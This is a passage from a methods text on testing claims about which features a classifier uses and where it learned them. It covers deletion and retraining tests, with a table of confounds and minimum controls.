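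These checks test whether the finished classifier uses a feature. They don't delete training samples, so they don't test the other part of the combined explanation, that the classifier learned the feature from particular samples. A tester could check this for the ratings by deleting the influential training reviews that contain ratings, retraining, and inverting the ratings in the test reviews again. If the classifier learned from those reviews to use ratings, fewer than 34% of the predictions should now flip. Deleting the same number of random training reviews, with the same mix of positive and negative labels, should lower that percentage less.

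### Matching claims to tests

Testing a claim about where the model learned a feature therefore requires deleting samples from the training set, then deleting the feature from the test inputs. Testing the other claims in the table requires only one kind of deletion. For TabPFN, or for worked examples in a prompt, retraining means running the model again with a changed input.

In tests that retrain the model, the remaining features or samples can hide the effect of a deletion by supplying the same information, so a tester who sees no change should also delete likely substitutes for what was removed.

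| Claim | Test | Main confound | Minimum control |
|---|---|---|---|
| This prediction uses feature X | Overwrite X in the input and run the same model | Distribution shift | Overwrite random features of the same number and shape, and try a second baseline value |
| The task needs X | Delete X from all the data, retrain and measure accuracy | Mask leakage, if the deleted positions differ between samples | Train a classifier on the masks alone, and compare with random deletion over several seeds |
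| The model learned X from these samples | Delete the samples, retrain, and check whether overwriting X now matters less | Changes in class balance | Delete equally many random samples from the same classes, with several seeds |
| Accuracy depends on cases that contain X | Score the same model on test cases with and without X | Other differences between the cases, such as difficulty | Match the two groups on label and difficulty, and compare with deleting random test cases |
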